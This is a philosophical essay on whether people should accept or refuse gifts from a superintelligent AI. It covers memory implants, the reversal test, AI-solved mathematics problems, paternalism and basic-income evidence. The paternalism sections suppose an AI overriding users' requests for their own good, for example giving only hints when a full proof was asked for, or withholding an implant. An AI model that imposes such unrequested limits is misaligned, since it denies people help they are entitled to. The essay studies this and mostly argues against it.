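Teaching people to use a power doesn't settle whether they should accept one that changes what they care about. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way, like the taste of a fruit she has never tried, and also changes her deepest preferences. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and love it, but they tell you that you can't understand what it is like until you become one.

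Suppose a woman is considering the memory implant, and we could somehow score her life out of 100, first by her current values and then by the values she would have after getting it.

| | By her present values | By her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Life without the implant | 70 | 30 |
| Life with the implant | 40 | 90 |

She should refuse by her present values and accept by her later ones. Whichever she does, she will probably think she chose well. Averaging the columns favours the implant, 65 to 50, but that assumes a point on one scale is worth the same as a point on the other, and it is hard to see what could make this true. She also has to guess the numbers in the right-hand column, because she has never held the later values.

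Paul suggests that people can choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like. That seems reasonable for a year abroad, but curiosity is a weak reason to risk losing one's memory.

A more practical answer is to ask earlier users. If 95% of people with the implant are glad they have it, that normally counts in its favour, but much less so if the implant itself makes them glad. An AI could design a pill that did nothing except make people glad they had taken it, and every user would recommend it. So the woman should look for evidence she can judge by her present values, such as whether users keep their friends and finish the projects they began before getting the implant. Even this may mislead her, because someone who drops an old project may have found a better one.

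This makes consent harder too. Surgeons explain an operation before asking a patient to agree to it. If Paul is right, nobody can explain what a radical enhancement would be like, so nobody can give fully informed consent to one. That doesn't mean the enhancement would wrong the person who agreed to it. Adults have children, emigrate and take religious vows without knowing how they will change, and others mostly respect these decisions. The woman can find out how large the change is likely to be and whether anyone could undo it, and she can ask herself again six months later to check that her wish is settled. But her later gratitude can't replace consent, because a giver could then justify any alteration by also altering the person to be grateful for it.

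### The reversal test

People might also refuse enhancements because they prefer whatever they already have. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, collect evidence that this preference is common. In one study, Californians chose between several combinations of price and reliability for their electricity. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. In that other group, 58.3% preferred their own service, and only 5.8% wanted the reliable one. It is unlikely that both groups just happened to have the service that suited them.

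Bostrom and Ord propose testing for this bias by asking people who think that increasing some quantity would make things worse whether decreasing it would also make things worse. Anyone who says yes is claiming that the present level is better than any level near it. Few of the possible levels can be best in this sense, so that person needs to explain why the present one is. For example, most people who think that higher human intelligence would be bad for the world don't want to lower it either, so they would have to explain why the current average is best.

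Sometimes people can give a good explanation. For example, making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would need new clothes and doorways. Others pass the test because they would prefer a move in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children, and he seems to think parents already have too much.

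The double reversal test is meant to deal with the costs and risks of making a change. Suppose a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, so people take a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will gradually become more intelligent than people were before the accident. Almost nobody would say they should damage their brains to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude from this that there is a strong case for using the therapy even if there had never been any poison.

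### Both arguments and the memory implant

Under the simple test, a healthy person who refuses the implant should be able to say why a better memory would be bad for her, since she would not want a slightly worse one either. Bostrom and Ord consider four general replies, which work rather differently for memory than for intelligence.

She might say that evolution has already found the right amount of memory. Bostrom and Ord reply to such claims that modern life makes new demands, and that evolution favours reproduction over happiness. But forgetting may still be useful. In 2006 the psychologists Parker, Cahill and McGaugh described a woman who could recall almost every day since her teens and found it exhausting, though the actress Marilu Henner has a similar memory and enjoys it. Asking whether "more memory" would be good may also be too crude, because a person might want to remember more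 of what she reads and less of a car crash.

The transition is a modest burden for one person, apart from the weekly retuning, which makes her dependent on the giver. Her best reply is that nobody knows whether her natural memory would return if the device failed. Bostrom and Ord rightly say that uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse, because the surprises could be good ones. But if losing her natural memory would be 20 times as bad as perfect recall would be good, she should refuse once the chance of losing it is above about 5%. This reply would not apply to a device that was certain to be safe.

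The last reply is that a radical enhancement might replace her with someone else, which could be bad for the person she is now. Bostrom and Ord compare this with growing up, which changes people profoundly and which nobody thinks is bad for children. The comparison helps only a little, because a child has few settled commitments to lose and can't stay a child anyway, whereas an adult may have a marriage and a life's work and can stay as she is. Bostrom and Ord also concede that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, since it is less surprising for a wide range to contain a best point, and those are the changes for which Paul's problem is worst. The reversal test is therefore most useful against someone who refuses a slightly better memory, and Paul's argument matters more when the offer is near-perfect recall.

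In a double test of memory implants, a disease weakens everyone's memory, implants bring it back to normal, and then the disease vanishes and recall climbs towards perfection. Most people would probably keep their implants, but perhaps only because removal could leave them with no memory at all. Their decision would then show how much they could lose by removing the implants, not that perfect recall was worth having. A fair test has to assume that doctors can remove the implants safely and return memory to its old level.

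With that change, the double test has an advantage over asking earlier users. The people in the story still have ordinary memories when the disease begins to fade, so they decide before perfect recall has altered their values. They still don't know what perfect recall would be like, though, which is the other half of Paul's problem.

Preferring the status quo is also not always a bias. Many people are attached to particular things, such as an old house, and would not swap them for something slightly better. Bostrom and Ord accept that such an attachment need not be irrational, and they aim their test at judgements about what would be good overall. The woman is deciding about her own life. If she is fond of the way she remembers her childhood, including the gaps, that is a real reason for her to refuse, though it would not justify stopping anyone else from accepting.

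### Small steps and trial periods

An AI could offer the implant in stages, each improving recall by a tenth. The woman would have a much better idea of what the next stage would be like, and each change to her values would be small. She could stop if she disliked how she was changing.

The danger is that her standards would change as she does. *The Tale of Gandhi and the Devil*, by Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner, is based on a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less opposed to murder. He could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very strongly opposed, so he accepts. When the next offer comes, he is slightly less opposed to murder than he was before. If each pill removes 1% of the remaining opposition, half of it is gone after 69 pills, although no single pill seemed to matter much. Bostrom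 and Ord use small steps for the opposite purpose. They repeat the poisoned-water story until average intelligence is far above today's, and ask at which step anyone should have objected. Their series has the same form as Gandhi's, so we can't tell whether the end is good from how acceptable each step looks. Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to choose a stopping point before the first pill, and to arrange to lose something he values if he goes past it.

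Reversible enhancements deal with some of this. Someone who has lived both with and without perfect recall knows what each is like and can compare them. But if she decides while the implant is running, she decides with the values it has given her. It would be better if the device switched itself off after three months and, after a month without it, she chose whether to restart it. She would then have something close to her old values again, and some memory of the trial. Her judgement still might not be neutral, because ordinary forgetting could now feel like a loss. Like the Californians with reliable electricity, she might prefer the implant mainly because she had got used to it.

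The implant on offer can't be tried this way until someone knows whether natural memory comes back. Doctors could find out first with volunteers whose memory is already failing and who have much less to lose. A healthy person who waits for the results gives up only a few years of better recall.

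## What is lost when a problem is solved for us

Even when a gift is safe, requires no skill and leaves the recipient's values alone, people may do better to achieve the same thing themselves. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), an essay by Jack Despain Zhou, describes a friend of his who asked Claude to improve the fastest software-assisted run through the video game Pokémon Blue. After a couple of days of prompting, the friend held the world record in a game he had never run. A faster run has no practical use, and people value such records for the work and skill behind them, so it is hard to see what the friend gained.

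The argument from achievement generalises from cases like this:

1. Some activities are valuable because people do them, and not only for what they produce.
2. When someone else supplies the result, people lose the occasion for the activity.
3. In some cases the activity was worth more than having the result sooner.
4. So people should sometimes refuse a result that they would like to have.

The second premise is often false. Newspapers print the answers to crosswords, and people still solve them. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia where computers hold the answer to every scientific question, and a man there who works on one without looking up the answer. Bostrom takes up the idea in *Deep Utopia* (2024), about a world where technology does everything better than people can. A pill could keep them fit without exercise, and a machine could write knowledge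 directly into their brains. He argues that people there could still adopt goals that require their own effort. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that drops it in would not achieve her goal.

But when an AI gives us a result, we lose the chance to be the first to find it. We also lose the chance to be needed, which golfers never had.

### Understanding, achievement and running one's own life

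Someone who complains that an AI has solved her problem may have lost any of three things: an understanding of why the answer is right, the achievement of reaching it through her own effort and skill, or her standing to direct her own life by deciding what to aim for and how to pursue it. A person can have one of these without the others. A student who works through a published proof understands the theorem but did not discover it. An athlete whose coach plans her meals, sleep and training can win a medal while deciding very little for herself.

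In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in people's best interests and offers them relief from the "fatigue" of making decisions. It chooses their dinner, their job, whom they date and how they vote. Once it reliably chooses better than they do, anyone who insists on deciding for themselves gets worse results. Krook holds that no reward could make up for losing the standing to direct one's own life. He compares people who accept the offer to the slaves whom American slave owners described as happy.

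The comparison doesn't establish that much. Krook cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. So the owners were wrong to think the slaves were content, and the case tells us little about people who really are. The owners also used force, while Krook's users give up their decisions willingly, at least at first. "No reward" is too strong for any single decision. A patient who lets a surgeon choose where to cut is no less in charge of her life. Krook's claim is more plausible for decisions that set a person's aims, or for all of a person's decisions taken together.

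In his essay *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky suggested a way to accept help without losing this standing. He starts from courts following precedent, which lets people predict the law and plan around it. A judge who picked the best outcome in each separate case would make planning much harder. Similarly, a superintelligence could improve the general conditions people live under and then leave them to make their own choices, instead of arranging each life for the best. Some people will choose badly and come to harm that the AI could have prevented. But the AI could still help a great deal. A pill that anyone can buy at a pharmacy, for example, is part of the general conditions. The dementia pill in particular gives people back the ability to run their own lives, so anyone who cares about that ability has a strong reason to accept it.

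### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have had to face the argument from achievement this year. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations could break down in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. On 8 September OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that such a flow can break down, and published both a written proof and a machine-checked one. About 10,000 AI agents using an unreleased OpenAI model found the breakdown, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). They took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026).

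Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign that someone had new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of bare true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground". They object to the race to solve problems as a benchmark, but accept that AI could speed up genuine study.

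Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but refused to sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he explains that many mathematicians, himself included, don't simply put understanding first. Some mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that. A very clear explanation of the AI's proof would make up for lost understanding, but it would do nothing for someone who wanted to find the proof themselves.

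Some of the harm also comes from rules that mathematicians made themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the postdoctoral researcher Levent Doğan points out that universities and journals rewarded the production of papers long before AI. He finds it strange to spend decades rewarding this and then blame machines for being good at producing papers.

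People starting their careers have the most to lose. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October, and 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The survey spread through email lists and word of mouth, and its organisers call it an informal temperature check, so the exact figure means little. Nearly everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other problems.

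The question also doesn't separate people who fear for their jobs from people who no longer see the point of the work, and the written comments include both. One respondent worried that a university would rather buy $2,000 of computing than pay a postdoc $40,000 a year. Another, who had written up proofs that an AI discovered, thought the papers were nice and good for a CV, "but I am not proud of them". A government could deal with the first worry by paying for more postdocs, but that would not make the second respondent proud of the papers. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, quotes a student who used to be very motivated but no longer felt like making any effort, because the models could do everything "with just a prompt".

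### Studying a proof afterwards

People can still study the AI's proof for as long as they like to try to understand the theorem, but the proof may not contain ideas they can grasp. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a logical proof, in which every step follows and a machine can confirm it, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that people can grasp and use elsewhere. A logical proof used to be intelligible as well, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without first understanding some of its main ideas. An AI can supply a logical proof that is not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede think that OpenAI gave mathematicians an answer, but that it was not yet clear whether it had given them a solution.

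November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge released it only as computer code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within two days, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with three AI systems. The guide depends on one central inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses without fully proving any of them (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years.

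In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn observes that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. That may change, since a superintelligence could presumably write a good textbook. But Cohn also argues that no teacher, book or video can give someone deep understanding, because she has to question the ideas and reconstruct them herself. If he is right, even with a well-explained proof she would still have to do most of the work of understanding it, which is some comfort to people who enjoy that work.

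Whether being given an answer leaves mathematicians understanding more or less depends on what they would have learned by continuing to search. Failed attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem helped to create algebraic number theory. If an oracle had told mathematicians in 1700 only that the theorem was true, they would have known one more fact but might have lost a reason to develop the theory. If it had given them a clear textbook on the theory, they might have had it more than a century early.

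People can learn from solved problems too. When Gowers was about 11 he tried to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem, not knowing that Euler had done so two centuries before. He wrote down the cubes and looked at the gaps between them:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- gaps: 7, 19, 37, 61
- gaps between those: 12, 18, 24
- and again: 6, 6

He found that *n*th powers always end in a constant row like this, and that the constant is *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He never proved the theorem, but when his teachers reached the topic he understood it much better than he would have otherwise. Euler's proof didn't spoil the problem for him because he hadn't heard of it. An adult researcher can't easily avoid hearing that a problem has been solved. Tao worries that AI is mining the good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even if a mathematician chooses not to read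 a proof, the problem is no longer open.

### Patients and researchers

Suppose a form of dementia kills 100,000 people a year. An AI offers a pill that cures it, and researchers would find a cure unaided in 20 years. If they refused the pill so that they could make the discovery themselves, two million people would die in the meantime. No one should stay ill so that a researcher can make a discovery. Cohn takes a similar view even in pure mathematics, where no lives are at stake. He tried for years to solve a problem before Maryna Viazovska solved it and won a Fields Medal. He would have liked to solve it himself, but says it would be unreasonable to hope that nobody else did.

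Refusing the pill would not even preserve the achievement. If the formula is already in a drawer, a researcher who declines to look and finds it again after 20 years has done something clever, but every patient she cures could have been cured earlier. Medical research would have become a test of skill that kept patients waiting for treatment. The argument from achievement therefore gets weaker as the result becomes more important.

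This suggests a distinction between problems we just want solved and problems where the work of solving them matters. One way to tell them apart is to ask what people would lose if the answer suddenly appeared. For dementia, they would lose almost nothing. A marathon runner who woke up at the finish line would lose what she entered the race for. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind who also replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts, gives the example of longitude. Working out a ship's position once took great effort and attracted prizes, and now satellites do it for anyone. Nobody regrets this, because sailors did the work to find out where they were.

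Many problems fall on both sides. For example, mathematicians had proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis was true, and those results now stand without the assumption. In such cases it helps to ask who is worse off for the wait. A climber who refuses a helicopter to the summit delays only herself. When mathematicians leave a question in pure mathematics open, much of the loss is theirs, but some of it falls on anyone who could have used the answer.

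Zhou would refuse much more than this. He rejects any future that "claims to solve all our problems for us", and wants one in which people can perfect themselves. He has a point, which is easy to miss when we consider one problem at a time. If AI solved every problem whose solution matters, the only work left would be work that people had kept for themselves, and some would miss being needed. That loss is a reason to regret that the world has changed, and perhaps to slow the change where nobody suffers from the delay, but it doesn't justify turning down the pill and leaving some people sick so that others have something important to do.

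### Moral questions and constitutions

Moral questions seem to be ones people have to work out for themselves. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argued that people usually shouldn't just take someone else's word on what is right, because acting well involves understanding why it is right. If a man apologises to his brother because an AI told him to, and uses words the AI wrote, he has not really apologised.

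However, others often need the answer. Suppose a reliable AI tells a farmer that his animals suffer far more than he realised and that he is wronging them. He might come to see this on his own after ten years of reflection, and be wiser for it, but the animals would have suffered for ten more years. He should change how he treats them now and work out the reasons afterwards. The case for thinking a question through alone is much stronger when the question is what to do with his own life and no one else needs the answer.

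A constitution is a harder case. An AI might draft one with fairer courts and fewer loopholes than any assembly could. But citizens who adopted it unread would miss the arguments and compromises through which opponents learn to live with each other. A constitution is also partly an agreement among citizens, which an AI can't make on their behalf even if it writes the text.

This objection has less historical support than one might expect. American officials drafted Japan's postwar constitution in about a week in February 1946. The Japanese parliament debated and altered the draft before adopting it, and nobody amended it in its first 75 years. Some Japanese politicians have wanted to replace it partly because foreigners wrote it, so authorship matters to people, but a constitution drafted by outsiders can evidently work. A country whose courts jail people without trial should probably take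 the AI's draft constitution, debate it quickly and change what it dislikes, while a country that is tolerably governed can take the time to write its own and ask the AI to look for mistakes.

### Hints, lessons and explanations

Recipients can often ask for help in a form that leaves them something to do. When they mainly need the solution, they can take the answer first and learn from it later. Patients can swallow the pill this year while biologists ask the AI to teach them how it works. When the main value is in solving the problem, lessons and hints should come first, and only those who ask should get the full answer. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues proposes something similar for training, which is that supervisors should give doctoral students small projects even when an AI could do them, since the students learn from the work and get a mentor. The same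 respondent wants mathematicians to reject AI companies' proofs until the companies have written them up properly, and suggests that the companies could hire people to do this.

But hints can add up to a solution. If only one of 1,024 plausible ways to attack a problem works, ten well-chosen yes-or-no hints will identify it, because each halves the number left. Even learning that a conjecture is true is a hint, because nobody then spends years looking for a counterexample. As with Gandhi's pills, it helps to choose a stopping point before the first hint, because the rest of the answer is always available. Another respondent tries to guide proofs personally and use AI only to fill in details, but admits to "reaching for it to prove technical lemmas more than I would like".

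## Paternalism: who decides which gifts are good for people

Suppose the AI noticed that this mathematician wanted to rely on it less, and began giving only hints whenever they asked for a complete proof. They might be grateful a year later, but the AI would have overruled a direct request for their own good. That is paternalism, and some people would rather go without help than accept it on those terms. Their argument goes like this:

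1. A giver may choose the form of a gift, or attach conditions to it, because it doesn't trust the recipient to choose well.
2. Some of the choices it takes over belong to the recipient.
3. People lose something when another's judgement replaces their own in such matters, even if the other judges better.
4. So people should sometimes refuse the gift, or accept it only on different terms.

The dispute is mostly about whether people really lose anything if the giver does judge better.

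### Withholding a gift and forbidding one

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a standard definition. One party acts paternalistically towards another if it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because it believes this will be good for the other. A government that bans healthy adults from having the memory implant, purely for their own good, meets all three conditions.

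An AI that could build the implant but never offers it may not be interfering with anyone. Dworkin finds interference the trickiest part of the definition of paternalism. He imagines a father who thinks one of his children is bad with money, and so leaves her share to another child to spend on her behalf. She had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty she lost.

Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* describes Seana Shiffrin's account, which does cover such cases. For Shiffrin, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for someone else's, on a matter that is the other person's to control, because they think their own is better. Refusing to help a friend put up shelves is therefore paternalistic if you refuse because you think he ought to learn carpentry, but not if you are just busy. Giving someone an option he has said he would rather not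 have can also be paternalistic. On this account, an AI acts paternalistically if it withholds the implant because people would use it foolishly. It also does so if it keeps offering the implant to a woman who has asked it to stop, because it thinks she is wrong to avoid the choice.

Shiffrin's account explains why such treatment is insulting, but the practical harm depends on whether the recipient can get the same help elsewhere. The friend can ask someone else about the shelves. If only the AI knows the formula of the dementia pill, patients die whether the AI keeps it secret or their government bans it. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might simply not offer some powers, but this is much milder than a ban only if people could get those powers another way.

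Paternalism isn't always wrong, even on Shiffrin's account. Begon discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Quong, in which he refuses to lend someone £50 because he fears they will spend it on heroin. Quong thinks Shiffrin can't call this paternalistic, because the money is his. Begon replies that Shiffrin can, because Quong is trying to influence what the borrower does with their own body. Begon's reply seems right, and many people would still refuse the loan.

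### When the giver knows better

The usual objection to paternalism is that the paternalist knows less. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people understand their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone who might interfere. Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), pointed out that such an argument supports only a presumption against interfering, because someone else might know better in a particular case. A superintelligence might know better in most cases.

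Suppose a woman would pick the better of two treatments 70% of the time, and the AI would pick it 95% of the time. If only the outcome matters, the AI should choose for her. But if the AI tells her which treatment it would pick and why, and she usually takes good advice, she gets most of the benefit and still decides for herself. So knowing more than someone is mainly a reason to advise them. To justify overruling her, the AI would have to show that she would ignore good advice and that the mistake would be serious.

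Quong draws a similar distinction in his definition of paternalism. He thinks paternalism involves a negative judgement about someone's reasoning, willpower or emotional control, and that noticing a person lacks some information through no fault of her own is not such a judgement. Nearly everyone lacks what a superintelligence knows, so an AI can explain things to people without insulting them.

Sometimes the negative judgement will be correct. David Enoch, whose view Begon also describes, thinks it is fine to believe that someone will choose badly if the evidence supports it, but wrong to act on that belief, because the person's autonomy is a reason to leave it out of the decision. Daniel Groll makes the related point that a competent patient's wishes are supposed to settle a medical decision. The patient would resent a doctor who merely weighed them against other considerations, even if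 the doctor ended up following them. If a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient because she fears he would refuse when he woke up, she wrongs him even if he would have agreed.

Peter de Marneffe thinks the objection to paternalism makes too much of small restrictions. Governments substitute their judgement for drivers' whenever they set a speed limit, and legislators who require seat belts aren't treating anyone as a child, only assuming that people make ordinary mistakes. His argument is convincing for seat belts, but a superintelligence would judge better than people on nearly everything. If it could intervene whenever the restriction was small and the benefit clear, it might do so fifty times a day. Even if each intervention mattered little, together they would mean that a person was no longer running her own life.

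One compromise is soft paternalism, which allows interference only with choices that aren't properly voluntary. In Mill's example, we may stop a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, but only for long enough to make sure he knows about the danger. If he still wants to cross, we have to let him. An AI could follow this rule by warning people and asking them to confirm. But if a choice is voluntary only when the person understands everything relevant, and the giver decides what is relevant, no human choice will ever qualify. Begon warns that people could use doubts about voluntariness as a pretext for overruling groups they distrust. So the rule needs a limit. For example, a choice could count as voluntary once the giver has explained as much as the person can take in and the person has had time to think.

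The AI also has less of an advantage in judging what a person should aim for. It might predict correctly that a struggling painter would be happier as a dentist. But he may value choosing his own career, and an AI that pushed him into dentistry would have failed to account for that. Mill went further, arguing that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode". His view can't be complete, since people can choose miserable lives for themselves, but it explains how a giver with better information could still be wrong to decide for them.

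### When a government forbids the gift

A government that bans a gift for people's own good is less able than the AI to judge whether the gift is good for them. It knows less than the AI about what the gift does, and less than its citizens about what they want. It may know more about how earlier users fared, but it can publish that information instead of banning the gift.

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Conly defends such bans in some cases. She argues that people often choose irrationally and defeat their own goals, so a government that stops them can help them get what they want. The argument is strongest for products like cigarettes, since many smokers wish they had never started. To justify banning the memory implant this way, a government would need evidence that most users regretted the implant by their own standards and that warnings hadn't helped. Even then, it could begin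 with a compulsory waiting period. Hardly anyone would regret the dementia pill, so Conly's argument doesn't support banning it.

Governments often have reasons for a ban besides paternalism. If lawyers who refuse the implant lose their clients, a ban protects them from pressure by other people. A ban on self-spreading robots protects everyone. De Marneffe notes that officials can always find some feeble non-paternalistic reason for a policy they favour on paternalistic grounds. A fair test is whether that reason would justify the ban by itself.

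One advantage a democratic government has over the AI is that citizens can vote it out. They can also vote for restrictions on themselves. People who know they decide badly in a crisis might support a law that makes everyone wait a month before getting an implant. Those who voted for it could hardly complain of paternalism, although the minority who voted against it still could.

### Conditions on welfare

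Governments have argued for decades about whether to attach conditions to help for the poor. The political scientist Lawrence Mead made the best-known case for conditions in *Beyond Entitlement* (1986) and *The New Paternalism* (1997). He thought American welfare had failed because it demanded too little of claimants, whatever the level of the payments. In his view, most long-term claimants agreed that adults ought to work, but their lives were too disorganised for them to manage it. He thought more choice would not help them because they couldn't act on the choices they already had, so he wanted officials to require work and check on claimants often. He also thought that citizens who receive support owe something in return.

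In 1996 Congress required many claimants to work and limited most families to five years of federally funded cash aid. The number of families on welfare then fell by more than half, and more single mothers took jobs. But the economy was booming, and Congress had also enlarged a tax credit for low-paid workers, so economists disagree about how much of these changes the conditions caused.

Mead's critics say that he treats poverty as a failure of character. In *A Genealogy of Dependency* (1994), the philosopher Nancy Fraser and the historian Linda Gordon traced how "dependency" became a reproach. In pre-industrial England most people depended on somebody, and few were ashamed of it. A man who worked for wages was a dependant too, because he had no property to live on. As wage labour spread, working men began to call themselves independent, and "dependent" came to mean paupers, slaves, colonised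 peoples and housewives. By the late twentieth century, Americans rarely called an office worker dependent on his employer. They used the word mainly for single mothers on welfare, and it suggested a flaw in their character.

This history suggests that people could refuse an AI-paid income out of shame, even though it might leave them no more dependent than their wages did. Mead could still be right that claimants are better off with jobs.

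### Cash or goods

The case for unconditional cash is that people have different needs and know what their own are. Suppose a household has $300 a month and spends $120 of it on food. If it got another $100 in cash, it would spend $140 on food and $260 on everything else. If it got $100 worth of groceries instead, it could buy another $40 of food and end up in the same position. But suppose it would spend $160 on food if it got another $200 in cash. A $200 food parcel would leave it with at least $40 more food than it wanted and $40 less of everything else. So a gift of goods is at best as good as the same value in cash, unless the giver knows better than the household what it needs.

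Economists recognise exceptions. Free soup is less attractive to the rich than free money, so it may reach the poor more reliably. Some people also can't turn money into what they need. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use a model from the economist Amartya Sen to describe this:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here b is what a person manages to do and be, x is her resources, s is the society she lives in, c is her own characteristics, and f is the way she uses what she has. Cash increases x. Someone with advanced dementia can do very little with more x, while the pill would protect c, which lets her use everything else. She also couldn't buy the pill with the AI's money, because nobody sells it until the AI releases the pill's formula. Goods can therefore be worth far more than cash when only the AI can supply the capability. The argument for cash still applies in part, because it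 is a reason to publish the pill's formula rather than offer a service in which the AI decides who needs treatment.

J-PAL's *Giving directly to support poor households* describes a study in Rwanda, released in 2018, that compared a nutrition programme with cash of roughly equal cost. The economists Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin found that neither improved children's diets or growth within a year. A much larger cash payment, of over $500 per household, improved both, so the size of the gift mattered more in this study than who decided how to spend it.

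*Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods* (Evans and Popova, 2017) reviewed 19 studies from Latin America, Africa and Asia and found that cash transfers reduced spending on alcohol and tobacco by 0.18 standard deviations on average, contrary to the common fear that poor people will spend the money on drink. An earlier version of the review (Evans and Popova, 2014) counted 44 estimates, of which only two showed a statistically significant increase, and both were small.

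The reason spending fell is less clear, since people usually spend more on alcohol and tobacco as their incomes rise. Evans and Popova point out that many programmes pay women, who may be less likely to buy these things, and that many come with advice. In Zimbabwe, for example, officials told recipients not to waste the money on drink. So some of this cash came with mild paternalism. Some people may also want help with temptation. In a survey in Hyderabad, 28% of households named something they would like to stop buying, most often alcohol or tobacco. A giver could let such households lock away part of their payment, which wouldn't be paternalistic because they would have asked for it.

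### What people do with a regular income

The AI-paid income has no conditions, so trials of unconditional payments are the closest evidence. One of the largest in the United States grew out of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's belief that people may need a basic income as AI replaces them at work, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) describes a trial in which two charities in Texas and Illinois randomly chose 1,000 of 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 and paid them $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 got $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

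People who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share in work or looking for it was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. The recipients used the extra time mostly for leisure and did not find better jobs. They spent most of the money on everyday goods and services. They said they were happier in the first year, but by the second they were no happier than the comparison group.

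These results disappointed people who had hoped that a basic income would help recipients return to college or find better work. They don't support Mead either, since most recipients kept working without supervision. A poor person who chooses an extra hour of leisure also gets something she wanted, even though it appears as a loss in employment figures.

Smaller payments have had smaller effects on work. Vivalt and colleagues cite Baby's First Years, which gave low-income American mothers $333 a month and did not change how much they worked. In 2025 its researchers reported that the money had made no clear difference to the children's development by age four.

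The results from Kenya are more encouraging. The charity GiveDirectly has been running a trial there since 2017, covering 14,474 households in 295 villages according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. In some villages it promised every adult a monthly income for 12 years. In others it promised the same income for two years, or paid a lump sum of $500. *Early findings from the world’s largest UBI study* gives the monthly amount as $22.50, though Michigan Public (2023) reported about $50.

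Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) report in *Universal Basic Income* that, over the first two years, people in villages with the basic income started more businesses and earned more from them. They moved from working for wages to working for themselves, without working less overall. A survey during the pandemic also found slightly less hunger, illness and depression among recipients.

According to OPB's *It’s one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), people in Kenya who got a lump sum opened even more businesses, and earned even more from them, than people who knew they would receive monthly payments for 12 years. A cautious giver who paid in small instalments, for fear that poor people would waste a large sum, would have left them with lower business earnings.

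Refusing or withholding such gifts can also lead to deaths. In 2025 the economists Edward Miguel, Michael Walker and colleagues reported that infant deaths fell by nearly half in poor Kenyan households that received about $1,000 each from a separate GiveDirectly programme.

### From $1,000 a month to twice the average wage

Nobody has tested anything like the AI-paid income. If the old average wage was $65,000 a year, each adult would receive $130,000, nearly 11 times the $12,000 a year paid in the American trial. In that trial, each extra dollar reduced a person's other income by about 16 cents. At the same rate, $130,000 would reduce it by about $21,000, or a third of the average wage. But there is no good reason to expect the same rate, because many people who would work a little less for $12,000 a year would stop working altogether for $130,000.

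The trial's participants also knew the money would end after three years, so leaving a job was risky, and their neighbours were still going to work. The Kenyan villages are a better model in that everyone there got the money and many expected it for years. But the villagers were very poor, and a small sum could start a business. In a country where AI-run factories make nearly everything, a new business might have no customers.

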